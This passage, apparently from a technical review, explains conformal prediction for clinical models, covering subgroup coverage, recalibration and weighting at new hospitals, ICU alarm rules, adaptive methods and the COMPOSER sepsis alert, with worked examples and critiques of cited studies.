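The conflict is sharper for prediction sets. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations*, tested four existing scores on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, with nine image classifiers and α = 0.10. They measured each image's difficulty by how much slight noise changed the classifier's output, then divided the images into 50 equal groups by difficulty. The score that produced the smallest sets covered only about 60% of its worst group, 30 points below the 90% target. The score that produced the largest sets missed the target by 6.5 points in its worst group.

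Computing a separate threshold for each difficulty group cut the gap for the first score from 30 points to 5, and the sets stayed much smaller than the largest ones. When Jang and Lee applied the same idea to predicting eyesight from retinal photographs, the interval widths followed the actual errors more closely than with the other methods. But the groups were small, so the intervals were wider than necessary and coverage exceeded the target.

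## Checking coverage in patient groups and at new hospitals

Suppose an ICU checks 1,000 blood-pressure intervals, one per patient, each reaching 16 mmHg either side of the forecast, and finds that 900 contained the true pressure. Coverage is 90%, which meets the target. But the intervals contained the true pressure for only 70 of the 100 sickest patients, compared with 830 of the other 900, or 92.2%. The sickest tenth of patients had 30% of the misses, which can't be seen from overall coverage alone.

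This can happen even when the two groups don't differ much. If the errors are Gaussian, a standard deviation of about 15 mmHg for the sickest patients and 9 mmHg for everyone else gives these numbers. With separate thresholds, the margin would be about 25 mmHg for the sickest patients and 15 mmHg for the others, and the average margin would stay at 16 mmHg.

### Why no method covers every patient

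Ideally, 90% coverage would hold for each patient, whatever their age, lactate and pressure trace. Vovk proved in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that such a guarantee is useless if it has to hold for every possible population. For almost every patient, the interval must then be infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α. With a yes-or-no outcome, the prediction set must include each answer with probability at least 1 − α. At α = 0.10, at least 80% of sets therefore contain both answers, leaving those cases undecided.

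The proof relies on the calibration set having no exact match for the new patient. Suppose a method usually gives a certain kind of patient an interval of 56 to 88 in one population, and a second population is identical except that patients within a tiny range around this one have pressures near 200. If the range is small enough, the calibration set will almost never include such a patient. The method then gets the same data and returns the same interval, which misses the new patient's pressure. To cover the patient's pressure in every such population, the interval has to include every pressure.

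The proof does not apply to features that many patients share exactly, such as sex or ward, which is why calibration by group works.

A weaker goal would be 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of patients, without naming the groups. Barber and colleagues show in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that a hospital can reach this goal by running the ordinary method at significance level α × δ. If α and δ are both 10% and at most 1% of all patients are missed, then a group of 10% has a miss rate of at most 10%, even if every miss falls in that group. But the hospital then needs 99% intervals, which were 1.6 to 2.2 times as wide as 90% intervals in the earlier table of error shapes. Barber and colleagues also prove that no method can do essentially better.

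### Groups chosen in advance

A hospital that chooses its patient groups beforehand can avoid this problem by calibrating a separate threshold for each one. The coverage guarantee then holds within every group, as it does in calibration by class. But it applies only to the chosen groups, so a hospital that calibrates by ward can still have poor coverage for patients over 80 in every ward.

Patient groups often overlap. An 80-year-old woman in the trauma ward, for example, belongs to three groups, defined by sex, age and ward. Two sexes, four age bands and five wards make 40 combinations, so at about 110 patients per combination the hospital would need about 4,400 patients. Barber and colleagues suggest computing a threshold for each group and using the largest one that applies to each patient. This is safe but can make intervals much wider than necessary.

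Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, build each patient's threshold by adding up adjustments for the groups the patient belongs to. Coverage in a group G is then at least 1 − α and at most

1 − α + (number of groups)/((n + 1) × share of patients in G)

With the 11 groups above, 10,000 calibration patients and a ward that holds 10% of them, coverage in the ward exceeds the target by at most 1.1 percentage points. With 1,000 calibration patients, the limit rises to 11 points, which no longer rules out infinite intervals. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to groups defined by features and outcome together, such as patients over 80 who die.

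### Missing measurements in 82 hospitals

Staff choose tests partly by how sick a patient looks and partly by hospital habit, so prediction errors can differ between patients with and without a given measurement. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) predicted death in hospital from the first day of ICU data, using 106,488 records from 82 eICU hospitals and 58,879 patients from six care units in MIMIC-IV.

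They gave each hospital or unit one of four jobs: training the model, choosing a measurement, calibrating or testing. They chose the measurement whose missing rate varied most between sites. Because they used separate sites for this, the choice didn't reuse any calibration outcomes. They then computed one threshold for patients with that measurement and another for patients without it. They repeated this with ten divisions of the eICU hospitals and 18 divisions of the MIMIC-IV units.

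The table shows the worst-group gap, meaning the larger of the two groups' distances from 90% coverage, in percentage points. The last column uses separate thresholds for patients with low, medium and high predicted risk.

| Data | Model | One threshold | By missing measurement | By predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | Logistic regression | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| eICU | Gradient boosting | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
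| eICU | Neural network | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| MIMIC-IV | Logistic regression | 8.3 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| MIMIC-IV | Gradient boosting | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| MIMIC-IV | Neural network | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

Separate thresholds narrowed the gap in all six settings, though chance could explain the small improvement for gradient boosting on eICU. Grouping by predicted risk did better in five of the six, and also when You and colleagues checked groups defined by every other eligible measurement. For gradient boosting on eICU, the largest of those gaps was 2.0 points with risk groups and 11.6 with the missing-measurement groups. But risk groups change whenever the hospital updates the model that defines them, and they don't guarantee coverage for patients who lack a measurement.

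These gaps are for patients pooled from all test hospitals. When You and colleagues computed the gap within each eICU hospital and averaged the results, the improvement fell from 1.9 points to 0.45 for logistic regression and from 1.2 points to 0.04 for the neural network. For gradient boosting, the gap grew by 0.23 points, an increase that could again be due to chance.

Pooling can mislead in two ways, which invented figures for patients without a recorded lactate make plain:

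- *Cancellation.* Hospitals A and B each have 100 such patients, with coverage of 80% at A and 100% at B. Pooled coverage is 90%, so the gap is zero, yet both hospitals are 10 points off.
- *Weighting.* Hospital A has 900 such patients with 90% coverage, and B has 100 with 70%. Pooled coverage is 88%, which looks acceptable because B contributes so few patients.

You and colleagues found that weighting accounted for the reversal with gradient boosting, and that cancellation removed most of the gain for the other two models. They recommend that researchers studying several hospitals report which groups they checked, how they weighted the hospitals, and whether they averaged before or after taking the worst group.

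Grouping by missing measurements also left the coverage of deaths very low. For gradient boosting on eICU, overall coverage was 89.5%, but only 16.1% of the patients who died had "death" in their prediction set. Multiplying each patient's predicted odds of death by 4 raised that figure to 59.3%, and dividing them by 4 lowered it to 2.4%, while overall coverage hardly changed. Neither adjustment alters the ranking of patients, so a hospital can't infer the coverage of deaths from the area under the curve. Calibrating by risk and outcome together raised the coverage of deaths to 90.8% but left 63.7% of patients without a definite prediction.

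### When the new hospital differs

Group calibration at one hospital does not guarantee coverage at another, because the calibration patients and the new ones are no longer exchangeable. The loss of coverage can be severe, but it was small for the sepsis mortality model calibrated in Boston, which missed the true outcome for 11.8% of eICU patients instead of 10%.

In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease, using records of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, 62.5% of whom had the disease. With 60 calibration patients and a 90% target, coverage on 61 test patients from the same hospital ranged from 80% to 98% across the models. Eniolade attributes the 80% to one model's poor probabilities, but the conformal coverage guarantee holds even for a weak model, and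 chance can produce such a shortfall in samples this small.

On patients from MIMIC-IV, coverage fell to between 21% and 25%. Eniolade used the public demonstration subset, which its publishers released for teaching and testing software. It had 97 usable patients, 23 of whom had kidney disease. Seven of the 24 features were missing for every patient, so he filled them in with typical values from Vellore. The models ranked the patients no better than chance.

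The logistic regression model gave every MIMIC-IV patient a single answer, and 23.7% of the answers were right. Since 23.7% of the patients had kidney disease, the model probably predicted it for all of them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about coverage at a typical new hospital, as Eniolade acknowledges, but it does show that a model can give every patient a single answer even when most of those answers are wrong.

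The choice of features can also determine how well coverage transfers. In *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*, Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026) predicted death from sepsis using gene activity in blood. Their data came from four separate studies, with 936 patients and 248 deaths in all. They trained and calibrated on three studies and tested on the fourth, using each study as the test set in turn. Against a 90% target, average coverage was 56.4% with 7,660 individual genes as features and 91.0% with 50 scores that each summarize a set of related genes.

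The summary scores may vary less between laboratories than single genes do, but the model built on them was weak, with an area under the curve of 0.56. A model with no information could reach 90% coverage here by predicting survival for 38% of patients and leaving the other 62% undecided, so the 91.0% coverage does not show that the sets were useful. When Shukla and colleagues calibrated with outcomes from the test group itself, coverage came close to 90% for every set of features, so the failure came from the difference between the groups. One of the four groups had only 35 patients and nine deaths, so its results are very uncertain.

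### Recalibrating on local patients

The most dependable way to restore coverage at a new hospital is to keep the model and compute a new threshold from local patients with known outcomes. The rank argument then applies again, provided later patients resemble the local calibration set. The width of the resulting intervals depends on how well the model predicts outcomes at the new hospital.

When a model transfers well to new data, recalibration can keep coverage close to the target with small prediction sets. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* recalibrated on 1,000 images from another collection and tested on 1,000 more. Coverage was 94.6%, 90.2% and 80.4% at targets of 95%, 90% and 80%, and only 6.4% of the sets contained more than one cell type at the 95% target.

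When a model transfers badly to a new hospital, recalibrating it on local data can restore coverage but leave most patients without a single answer. *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis* tested several networks on retinal scans from other sites, with and without recalibration on 10% of the local scans. For one network at one site, recalibration raised coverage from 75.4% to 95.4% but cut the share of scans with a single answer from 94.8% to 20.7%. At another site, where the same network already had 92.1% coverage, recalibration raised coverage to 95.0% and cut the share with a single answer only from 95.0% to 91.4%.

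Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, tested whether a larger calibration set from the original source could replace calibration on data from the new one. They trained a model to assign pancreatic tumors to one of two subtypes, using 140 tumors from one collection, and tested it on 150 from another. With three times as many calibration tumors from the first collection, coverage was 93.3%, 82.0% and 76.7% at targets of 95%, 90% and 80%, and the model left 20% of cases undecided at the 95% target. Calibrating on part of the second collection, with 37 tumors of the rarer subtype, raised coverage to 98.4%, 97.3% and 89.3%. The model then referred about 61% of cases to a person at the 95% target, compared with 7% at the 80% target.

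### Weighting by similarity

A new hospital often has plenty of patient records before it has enough known outcomes. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a method that needs only the records. Each calibration patient gets a weight w, which is how common such patients are at the new hospital divided by how common they are at the old one. The threshold is the smallest score q for which

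(total weight of calibration patients with scores up to q) ≥ (1 − α) × (total weight of all calibration patients + weight of the new patient)

If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary conformal rank. If the new patient's weight exceeds α times the total on the right, the interval is infinite because the calibration set has too few similar patients.

Suppose 80 of 100 calibration patients had planned surgery and 20 had trauma, and the new hospital treats equal numbers of each. A surgical patient's weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a trauma patient's is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The usual estimate of the *effective sample size*, which *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) uses to measure the loss of reliability, is

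(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 100² / 156.25 = 64

The 100 patients provide about as much information as 64 would, so coverage varies more from one calibration set to another. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) proves that no method can avoid this kind of loss, because it comes from the difference between the hospitals.

In this example, the hospital needs to know only each group's share of patients. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves a coverage guarantee for that case. With many features, the hospital has to estimate the weights, usually by training a classifier to predict which hospital a patient came from. If the classifier gives a patient probability p of coming from the new hospital, the weight is proportional to p/(1 − p).

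Tuwani and Beam (2023), in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, tried this on pairs of eICU hospitals, with a 90% coverage target. They predicted death, which of eight conditions a patient had, and the remaining days in the ICU. The table gives the share of evaluations in which coverage fell below 90% and the average size of the prediction sets or intervals.

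| Prediction | Below 90%, unweighted | Below 90%, weighted | Size, unweighted | Size, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 63% | 5% | 1.31 outcomes | 1.64 outcomes |
| Conditions | 78% | 27% | 4.85 | 6.81 |
| Remaining stay | 60% | 10% | 7.9 days | 34.0 days |

An interval of 34 days is useless when the median ICU stay is about two days, although Tuwani and Beam call the weighted sets efficient. If weighted coverage had been almost exactly 90%, far more than 5% of the estimates would have fallen below 90% by chance, so the weighted sets were probably over-conservative for deaths. The hospitals also differed greatly. The classifier's area under the curve averaged 0.94, so most patients at one hospital resembled few at the other, and a few calibration patients must have received most of the weight.

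Weighting improved coverage in ethnic groups that the method doesn't target. For predictions of death, coverage met the target level in five of six groups with weighting and in one without it.

Weighting assumes that patients with the same features have the same distribution of outcomes at both hospitals. Different treatments, devices or definitions of the outcome break this assumption, and a hospital cannot detect the problem from records without outcomes. In the pancreatic study, coverage was 84.7% with or without weighting, against a 95% target. A classifier could barely tell the two collections apart by the genes that define the subtypes, so the weights had little to correct. The relation between genes and labels had probably changed.

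If only the death rate differs, the remedy is simpler. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that weights can correct for the difference as long as the patients who die resemble those who died at the old hospital, and the survivors resemble its survivors. Under the same condition, calibrating each class separately maintains coverage in each class without weights.

A third method, from Gibbs and colleagues, needs no new outcome data. The hospital lists possible shifts in advance, such as more elderly patients or more trauma, and the method guarantees coverage under all of them at once. Like weighting, it protects only against changes in the patient mix.

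### Why a lower α is no dependable cure

If a hospital's 90% intervals cover only 80% of its patients, raising the target to 95% may not fix the shortfall, because α determines coverage only among patients like the calibration patients. Suppose errors are Gaussian at both the old and new hospitals, but twice as large at the new one. Intervals calibrated for 90% coverage at the old hospital then contain the outcome for 59% of patients at the new one. Raising the target to 95% increases this to 67%, and raising it to 99% increases it to 80%. Reaching 90% would require α = 0.001 and at least 999 calibration patients. The hospital could find that value of α only by collecting local outcomes, which it could instead use to recalibrate directly.

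Coverage rises just as slowly in real data when α is lowered. In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026) used photographs from India to calibrate a model that grades diabetic eye disease, then tested it on an outside collection of 1,744 photographs. Raising the target coverage from 90% to 95% increased actual coverage only from 67.6% to 74.1%. In the pancreatic study, lowering α from 0.20 to 0.05 increased coverage from at least 81% to about 85%.

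A better score can sometimes raise coverage with little increase in set size. On another external dataset, Hasan and colleagues compared a standard score with one that returns only sets of adjacent grades, both at a 95% target. For one of their networks, coverage of severe disease rose from 75.0% to 94.5%, while the average set grew only from 2.89 to 3.03 grades. But they found that the new score didn't restore the coverage guarantee.

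Wider prediction sets don't prove that a system has adapted to new data. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* tested a model on images from a different kind of device. The average set grew from 1.56 to 1.89 diagnoses, but coverage fell from 90.4% to 84.2%.

### An audit procedure

The following procedure assumes a 90% target and a lowest acceptable coverage of 85%. Other targets need other counts.

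1. **Run the system silently at the new hospital.** Record its intervals or sets without showing them to clinicians, and wait for the outcomes.
2. **List the groups before looking at any results.** Include each outcome class, three bands of predicted risk, patients with and without the main laboratory tests, age bands, sex, ethnicity, and each ward. Check each hospital separately.
3. **Take one forecast per patient**, made at the same point in every stay. Coverage can also change during a stay, which needs a check of its own.
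4. **Collect at least 50 patients in each group, and 300 where possible.** A random sample of 500 contains only about 50 of the sickest tenth, so the hospital should sample small groups more heavily.
5. **Count the misses in each group** and compare them with the table below.
6. **Record the share of undecided cases and empty sets**, and how often each kind of single answer was right.

The limits in the table come from the binomial distribution. A group whose true coverage is 85% or less has at most a 5% chance of having no more misses than the number in the second column, and a group whose true coverage is 90% or more has at most a 5% chance of having at least as many misses as the number in the third.

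| Patients in the group | Accept: misses at most | Recalibrate: misses at least | Chance of acceptance if coverage is 90% | Chance of recalibration if coverage is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 10 | 25% | 56% |
| 100 | 8 | 16 | 32% | 87% |
| 200 | 21 | 28 | 65% | 99% |
| 300 | 34 | 40 | 81% | over 99% |

If the result falls between the two limits, the hospital should keep collecting data on more patients. In the opening example, coverage is 70% for the sickest tenth of patients. A sample of 50 patients from that group would reach the recalibration limit 96% of the time.

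A fixed cutoff without a sample size works less well. Eniolade's checklist requires coverage of at least 90% on outside patients and a change of no more than 5 points. With 97 patients, a system whose true coverage is exactly 90% would fail the 90% requirement about half the time. Checking many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If ten independent groups each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. If a single group narrowly reaches the limit, checking a second batch of patients can show whether the problem is real.

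Some changes, such as a new version of the model, a new monitor or laboratory method, or a new definition of the outcome, should trigger recalibration without waiting for misses. A jump in the share of undecided cases is a reason to start an audit early, because it is visible before outcomes are known. But a steady share doesn't rule out a problem. The kidney model gave every patient a single answer, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong.

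The audit patients can serve as the new calibration set, but the hospital then needs other patients to check coverage after recalibration. For yes-or-no outcomes, the system should show patients as undecided until their group has enough calibration patients to give a finite threshold.

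## Intervals in ICU alarms and repeated forecasts

Early-warning systems usually turn a forecast into an alarm. Whether a lower α then produces more alarms or fewer depends on the alarm rule. Take a limit of 65 mmHg and the half-widths from the 19 calibration errors, 11 mmHg at α = 0.20 and 16 mmHg at α = 0.10. A unit could use either of two rules:

- *Lower-end rule.* The alarm sounds when the lower end of the interval is below 65, meaning that the pressure may fall too low. A forecast of 78 has an interval of 67 to 89 at α = 0.20, which gives no alarm, and 62 to 94 at α = 0.10, which does.
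- *Upper-end rule.* The alarm sounds when the upper end is below 65, meaning that the whole interval is too low. A forecast of 52 has an interval of 41 to 63 at α = 0.20, which sets off the alarm, and 36 to 68 at α = 0.10, which doesn't.

Over-conservative intervals therefore cause false alarms under the lower-end rule and missed drops under the upper-end rule. Suppose a 20-bed unit makes hourly forecasts, or 480 a day, and the forecasts follow a bell curve with an average of 80 mmHg and a standard deviation of 10 (invented figures):

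| Rule | Alarm at α = 0.20 | Alarms per day | Alarm at α = 0.10 | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end below 65 | forecast below 76 | 165 | forecast below 81 | 259 |
| Upper end below 65 | forecast below 54 | 2 | forecast below 49 | 0.5 |

An alarm based on the forecast alone would sound 32 times a day. A unit could also combine the rules, with an urgent alarm for the upper end of the interval and a quiet flag for the lower end. The flagged band is then as wide as the interval, 22 mmHg at α = 0.20 and 32 mmHg at α = 0.10.

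### What the guarantee limits

Under the lower-end rule, the system misses a drop only if the true pressure lies below the interval, so missed drops make up at most a share α of all forecasts. Under the upper-end rule, it raises a false alarm only if the true pressure lies above the interval, so the same limit applies to false alarms. Coverage doesn't limit false alarms under the lower-end rule or missed drops under the upper-end rule.

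Even the limit on missed drops is weak, because if drops are rare, a system can miss all of them and still meet its target, as it can with deaths. Calibration by class solves this problem too. To catch 90% of drops, the unit calibrates only on patients whose pressure fell below 65. With 19 such patients, the alarm sounds whenever a forecast is no higher than the 18th smallest of their forecasts. By the rank argument, a new patient whose pressure is going to drop has at least a 90% chance of setting it off. The number of false alarms depends on how well the model separates these patients from the rest.

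If a unit uses only the lower end of the interval, it can calibrate that end alone. When errors are symmetric, a lower limit that 10% of pressures fall below is about as far from the forecast as the lower end of an 80% interval, so the margin is about 11 mmHg instead of 16.

A clinician who prepares for the worst value in the interval is in effect using the lower-end rule. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, review a proof that this kind of caution, choosing the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad, is the best policy for someone who knows only the set and its coverage and wants protection against the worst case. They find no single best rule for someone who wants the best result on average, because the set doesn't show which of its members are more likely. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) looks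 for the rule with the lowest expected loss under the worst population that the coverage guarantee allows.

### Covering a whole day

Suppose the system forecasts the pressure for each of the next 24 hours, with a 90% interval for each hour. On average, 2.4 of the 24 intervals will miss the true pressure. If the misses were independent, all 24 intervals would contain the true pressure for 8% of patients (0.9²⁴). The real figure is probably higher because errors on one patient tend to occur together, but it can't be calculated from the hourly guarantee alone.

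The simplest way to cover all 24 hours together is to divide α by 24. The chance of at least one miss is never more than the sum of the chances for each hour, so an α of 0.10/24, or 0.42%, for each hour keeps the total at or below 10%. This holds however the errors are related. It has two costs:

- A finite threshold at 0.42% needs at least 239 calibration patients.
- The intervals widen about 1.7-fold if the errors are Gaussian, 2.4-fold if they are Laplace and 2.8-fold for a Student t with 4 degrees of freedom. An interval 32 mmHg wide would grow to about 56, 76 or 88 mmHg.

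A less conservative method is to score each calibration patient by the largest of the 24 hourly errors, as Brodeur and colleagues did with radiation doses. Nine patients are then enough for a finite threshold at α = 0.10. Forecasts for later hours are usually worse, so the team should first divide each error by the typical error for that hour, estimated from the training patients. Otherwise the large errors in late hours would make the intervals for early hours unnecessarily wide.

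How much width this saves depends on how closely a patient's errors move together. For independent Gaussian errors the threshold is 2.85 standard deviations, close to the 2.87 from dividing α. If a patient's scaled errors were equal in size at every hour, it would be 1.64, the same as for a single hour. Other methods estimate the dependence between hours with a copula, a model of how several quantities vary together. They can narrow the intervals further but need enough patients to estimate the dependence well.

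A unit can also relax the target by using each patient's third-largest error as the score. At least 90% of patients will then have no more than two missed hours.

Doctors can make many decisions without forecasting the whole path. Before moving a patient to an ordinary ward, a doctor may only want to know whether the pressure will stay above 65 for the next day. The team can train a model to forecast the lowest pressure in the next 24 hours and calibrate a lower limit for it. Each patient has one outcome, so the team doesn't need to divide α.

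### Coverage during one patient's stay

Intervals with 90% coverage at each hour could contain the true pressure every hour for nine patients in ten and never for the tenth. *Conformal Predictions for Longitudinal Data* (Batra, Mercuri and Khraishi, 2023) calls coverage over patients at a given time *cross-sectional* and coverage over time for one patient *longitudinal*. Ordinary calibration with one error per patient gives only cross-sectional coverage.

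Their method, called LPCI, tries to provide both by learning from each patient's own recent errors:

1. Train one forecasting model on all patients and record its errors over time.
2. Summarize each patient's past errors as weighted averages in which recent errors count most.
3. Train a second model to predict the percentiles of the next error from those averages and the patient's identity.
4. Add two of the predicted percentiles to the forecast, choosing the pair that gives the narrowest interval with the required coverage.
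5. Retrain the second model whenever new measurements arrive.

In experiments, the method reached the expected cross-sectional coverage and matched or beat earlier methods on longitudinal coverage. One earlier method, a version of temporal quantile adjustment, guaranteed longitudinal coverage but produced infinitely wide intervals at up to 4% of time points.

LPCI avoids infinite intervals by weakening the guarantee. Its coverage approaches the target only as the series grows long, and a two-day ICU stay yields just 48 hourly errors. A new patient also has no past errors, so the method fills the first hours, when the patient is often least stable, with zeros, as if the earlier forecasts had been perfect.

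### Adjusting α as errors occur

Adaptive conformal methods drop the exchangeability assumption and correct the interval after each result. Susmann and colleagues describe the original version. Write α for the target error rate and αₜ for the level in use at hour t. After each measurement,

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is a learning rate that the team chooses. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

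Whatever the data do, the distance between average coverage and the target after T hours is at most

(1 + γ)/(γT)

when the method sets widths from a list of past errors. With γ = 0.05 this is 21/T, or 44 percentage points after a 48-hour stay. Guaranteed coverage within 5 points of the target would take 420 hours, more than 17 days. With γ = 0.5, the limit after 48 hours is about 6 points, but the intervals then swing much more.

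If a patient begins to bleed and the interval misses twice in a row at γ = 0.05, αₜ falls from 0.10 to 0.055 and then to 0.01, which is below the smallest level at which the 19 calibration errors give a finite interval. For the next eight hours the interval contains every possible pressure, so the alarm sounds at every forecast under the lower-end rule and can't sound at all under the upper-end rule. At γ = 0.5, a single miss causes eight such hours.

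Average coverage doesn't measure this behavior. Susmann and colleagues point out that a method could reach 50% coverage by alternating between intervals of zero and infinite width. To check for this, they suggest adding up the changes in width from one step to the next, a measure they call *path length*. Newer algorithms choose the learning rate automatically, for instance by running several copies with different rates and combining them. Susmann and colleagues' case study applied these methods to influenza in the United States, where forecasters can follow one series for years.

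An ICU may do better to update αₜ once per patient instead of once per hour. The unit would check one forecast from each stay and adjust αₜ for the next patient. After 1,000 patients, the bound at γ = 0.05 is 2.1 points, even if the mix of patients has changed. This corrects slow drift across the unit but can't ensure coverage during any one patient's stay.

Treatment complicates both versions. If an alarm forecasts a blood pressure of 55 mmHg and a nurse prevents the drop by raising the vasopressor dose, the measured pressure may be 72 mmHg. If that value falls outside the interval, the method counts a useful warning as a miss and widens the next interval. A team that updates thresholds after the system goes live should record which patients received treatment because of an alarm.

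### COMPOSER: conformal prediction as a check on the input

A sepsis alarm developed at the University of California San Diego (UCSD) uses conformal prediction for a different purpose. In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (2021), Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues present COMPOSER, which predicts each hour whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next 4 to 48 hours. It works in four steps:

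1. A neural network compresses the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a short list of numbers, giving less weight to old measurements.
2. The system compares this list with two stored collections of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without.
3. For each collection it computes a p-value for the new case. If both p-values are 0.05 or less, it labels the hour "indeterminate" and gives no prediction.
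4. Otherwise, a second network estimates the risk of sepsis, and a high risk sets off an alarm.

COMPOSER's conformal step tests whether a case resembles earlier ones. Its significance level of 0.05 therefore doesn't limit how often the system misses sepsis, and COMPOSER has no coverage guarantee for the outcome. Lowering the level to 0.01 would leave fewer cases without an answer, because a case would have to be more unusual before the system set it aside. Lowering the level in the sepsis mortality study has the opposite effect.

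If the stored examples were a random sample of past cases, the system would set aside at most about 5% of similar cases. It set aside 14% to 25% of hours in the six patient groups studied. Shashikumar and colleagues selected the stored examples by how complete the data were and how well the model had classified them, rather than at random, which makes an ordinary patient with missing tests look unusual. Overall, the system set aside about 20% of hours without sepsis and 8% of hours with it. Typically, about 1% of patients with sepsis had all their sepsis hours set aside.

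In the ICUs of a second hospital system, COMPOSER gave 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network given the same inputs. For a full 20-bed unit, that is about 21 false alarms a day instead of 142. In the same system's emergency departments, the rates were 0.038 for COMPOSER and 0.172 for the ordinary network.

It is hard to credit the conformal step with this reduction, because COMPOSER also weights old measurements differently from the ordinary network and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The share of correct alarms in the ICUs was also nearly the same, at 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the ordinary network. If the reduction and these shares describe the same alarms, the ordinary network must also have raised about six times as many correct alarms as COMPOSER, which is hard to reconcile with thresholds set for the same sensitivity.

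Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by risk score and by the amount of missing data, so that a case with many missing tests could prompt staff to order laboratory tests.

### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

UCSD later deployed the system in two emergency departments, where nurses saw each alarm as a message in the patient's record. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. Nurses received an average of 1.65 alerts each per month and answered more than half by saying they would notify a doctor immediately.

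After the launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model fitted to the earlier period and adjusted for trends, seasons and severity of illness predicted that 11.4% would have died without the system, with a 95% interval from 9.8% to 13.0%. The estimated reduction is 1.9 percentage points, or 22 deaths in five months. Of these patients, 53.4% received the full set of recommended early treatments, compared with a predicted 48.4%.

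The mortality estimate depends heavily on the statistical model. Observed mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points, which chance could explain in groups of this size. The other 1.1 points of the estimated fall come from the model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

The alerts may also have changed who counted as having sepsis. The definition requires a suspicion of infection, which the COMPOSER researchers had identified from orders for blood cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. Boussina and colleagues' counts give 7.2 patients with sepsis a day before the launch and 7.9 after it, while deaths stayed at about 0.75 a day. If the additional patients were milder cases, the mortality rate would fall even if the alerts saved no one. But the typical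 severity score at the onset of sepsis didn't change, and the later period ran from December to April, when infections are common, which could also explain the increase in cases.

Boussina and colleagues note that the study was not randomized, had no comparison group from the same months and didn't examine harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. The study tested the whole alert program, including the attention that a new program brings. No group of patients had the same alarm without the conformal step, so the mortality result is weak evidence about the effect of conformal prediction.

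The same group later added a second check for uncertain cases. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, had a language model read the clinical notes whenever the sepsis risk score lay between 0.5 and 0.75. The model extracted signs and symptoms, and separate calculators used these to rank the possible diagnoses. In these cases, an alarm sounded only if severe sepsis was among the top five and the notes suggested a bacterial infection. Scores above 0.75 set off the alarm directly.

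Across 754 emergency visits in 2024, false alarms fell from 0.034 to 0.0086 per patient per hour, while sensitivity stayed at 70.8%. The share of correct alarms rose from 25.1% to 58.2%. The result suggests that, before referring undecided cases to a clinician, a system can settle many of them with information it hasn't yet used, although the limits of 0.5 and 0.75 were not conformal thresholds.

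### How clinicians respond when a system gives no answer

Calculations of the benefit of deferral usually assume that clinicians judge a deferred case as well as they would without the system. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states, almost all of whom practiced hospital medicine. Each clinician read descriptions of nine real patients with acute respiratory failure and chose whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids. They judged the first three cases without AI, and for the other six, a model estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were.

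Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the predictions. For the other 134, the system withheld the wrong ones and showed the message "the model defers to you". It also withheld a few correct predictions, about 11% of those it hid. The table gives the results for the conditions that the model got wrong or withheld:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments not given | Unneeded treatments given |
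|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the unneeded treatments that wrong predictions had caused. But clinicians still missed 42% of the needed treatments, compared with 31% without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although all of them had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had. However, the experienced group also included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference.

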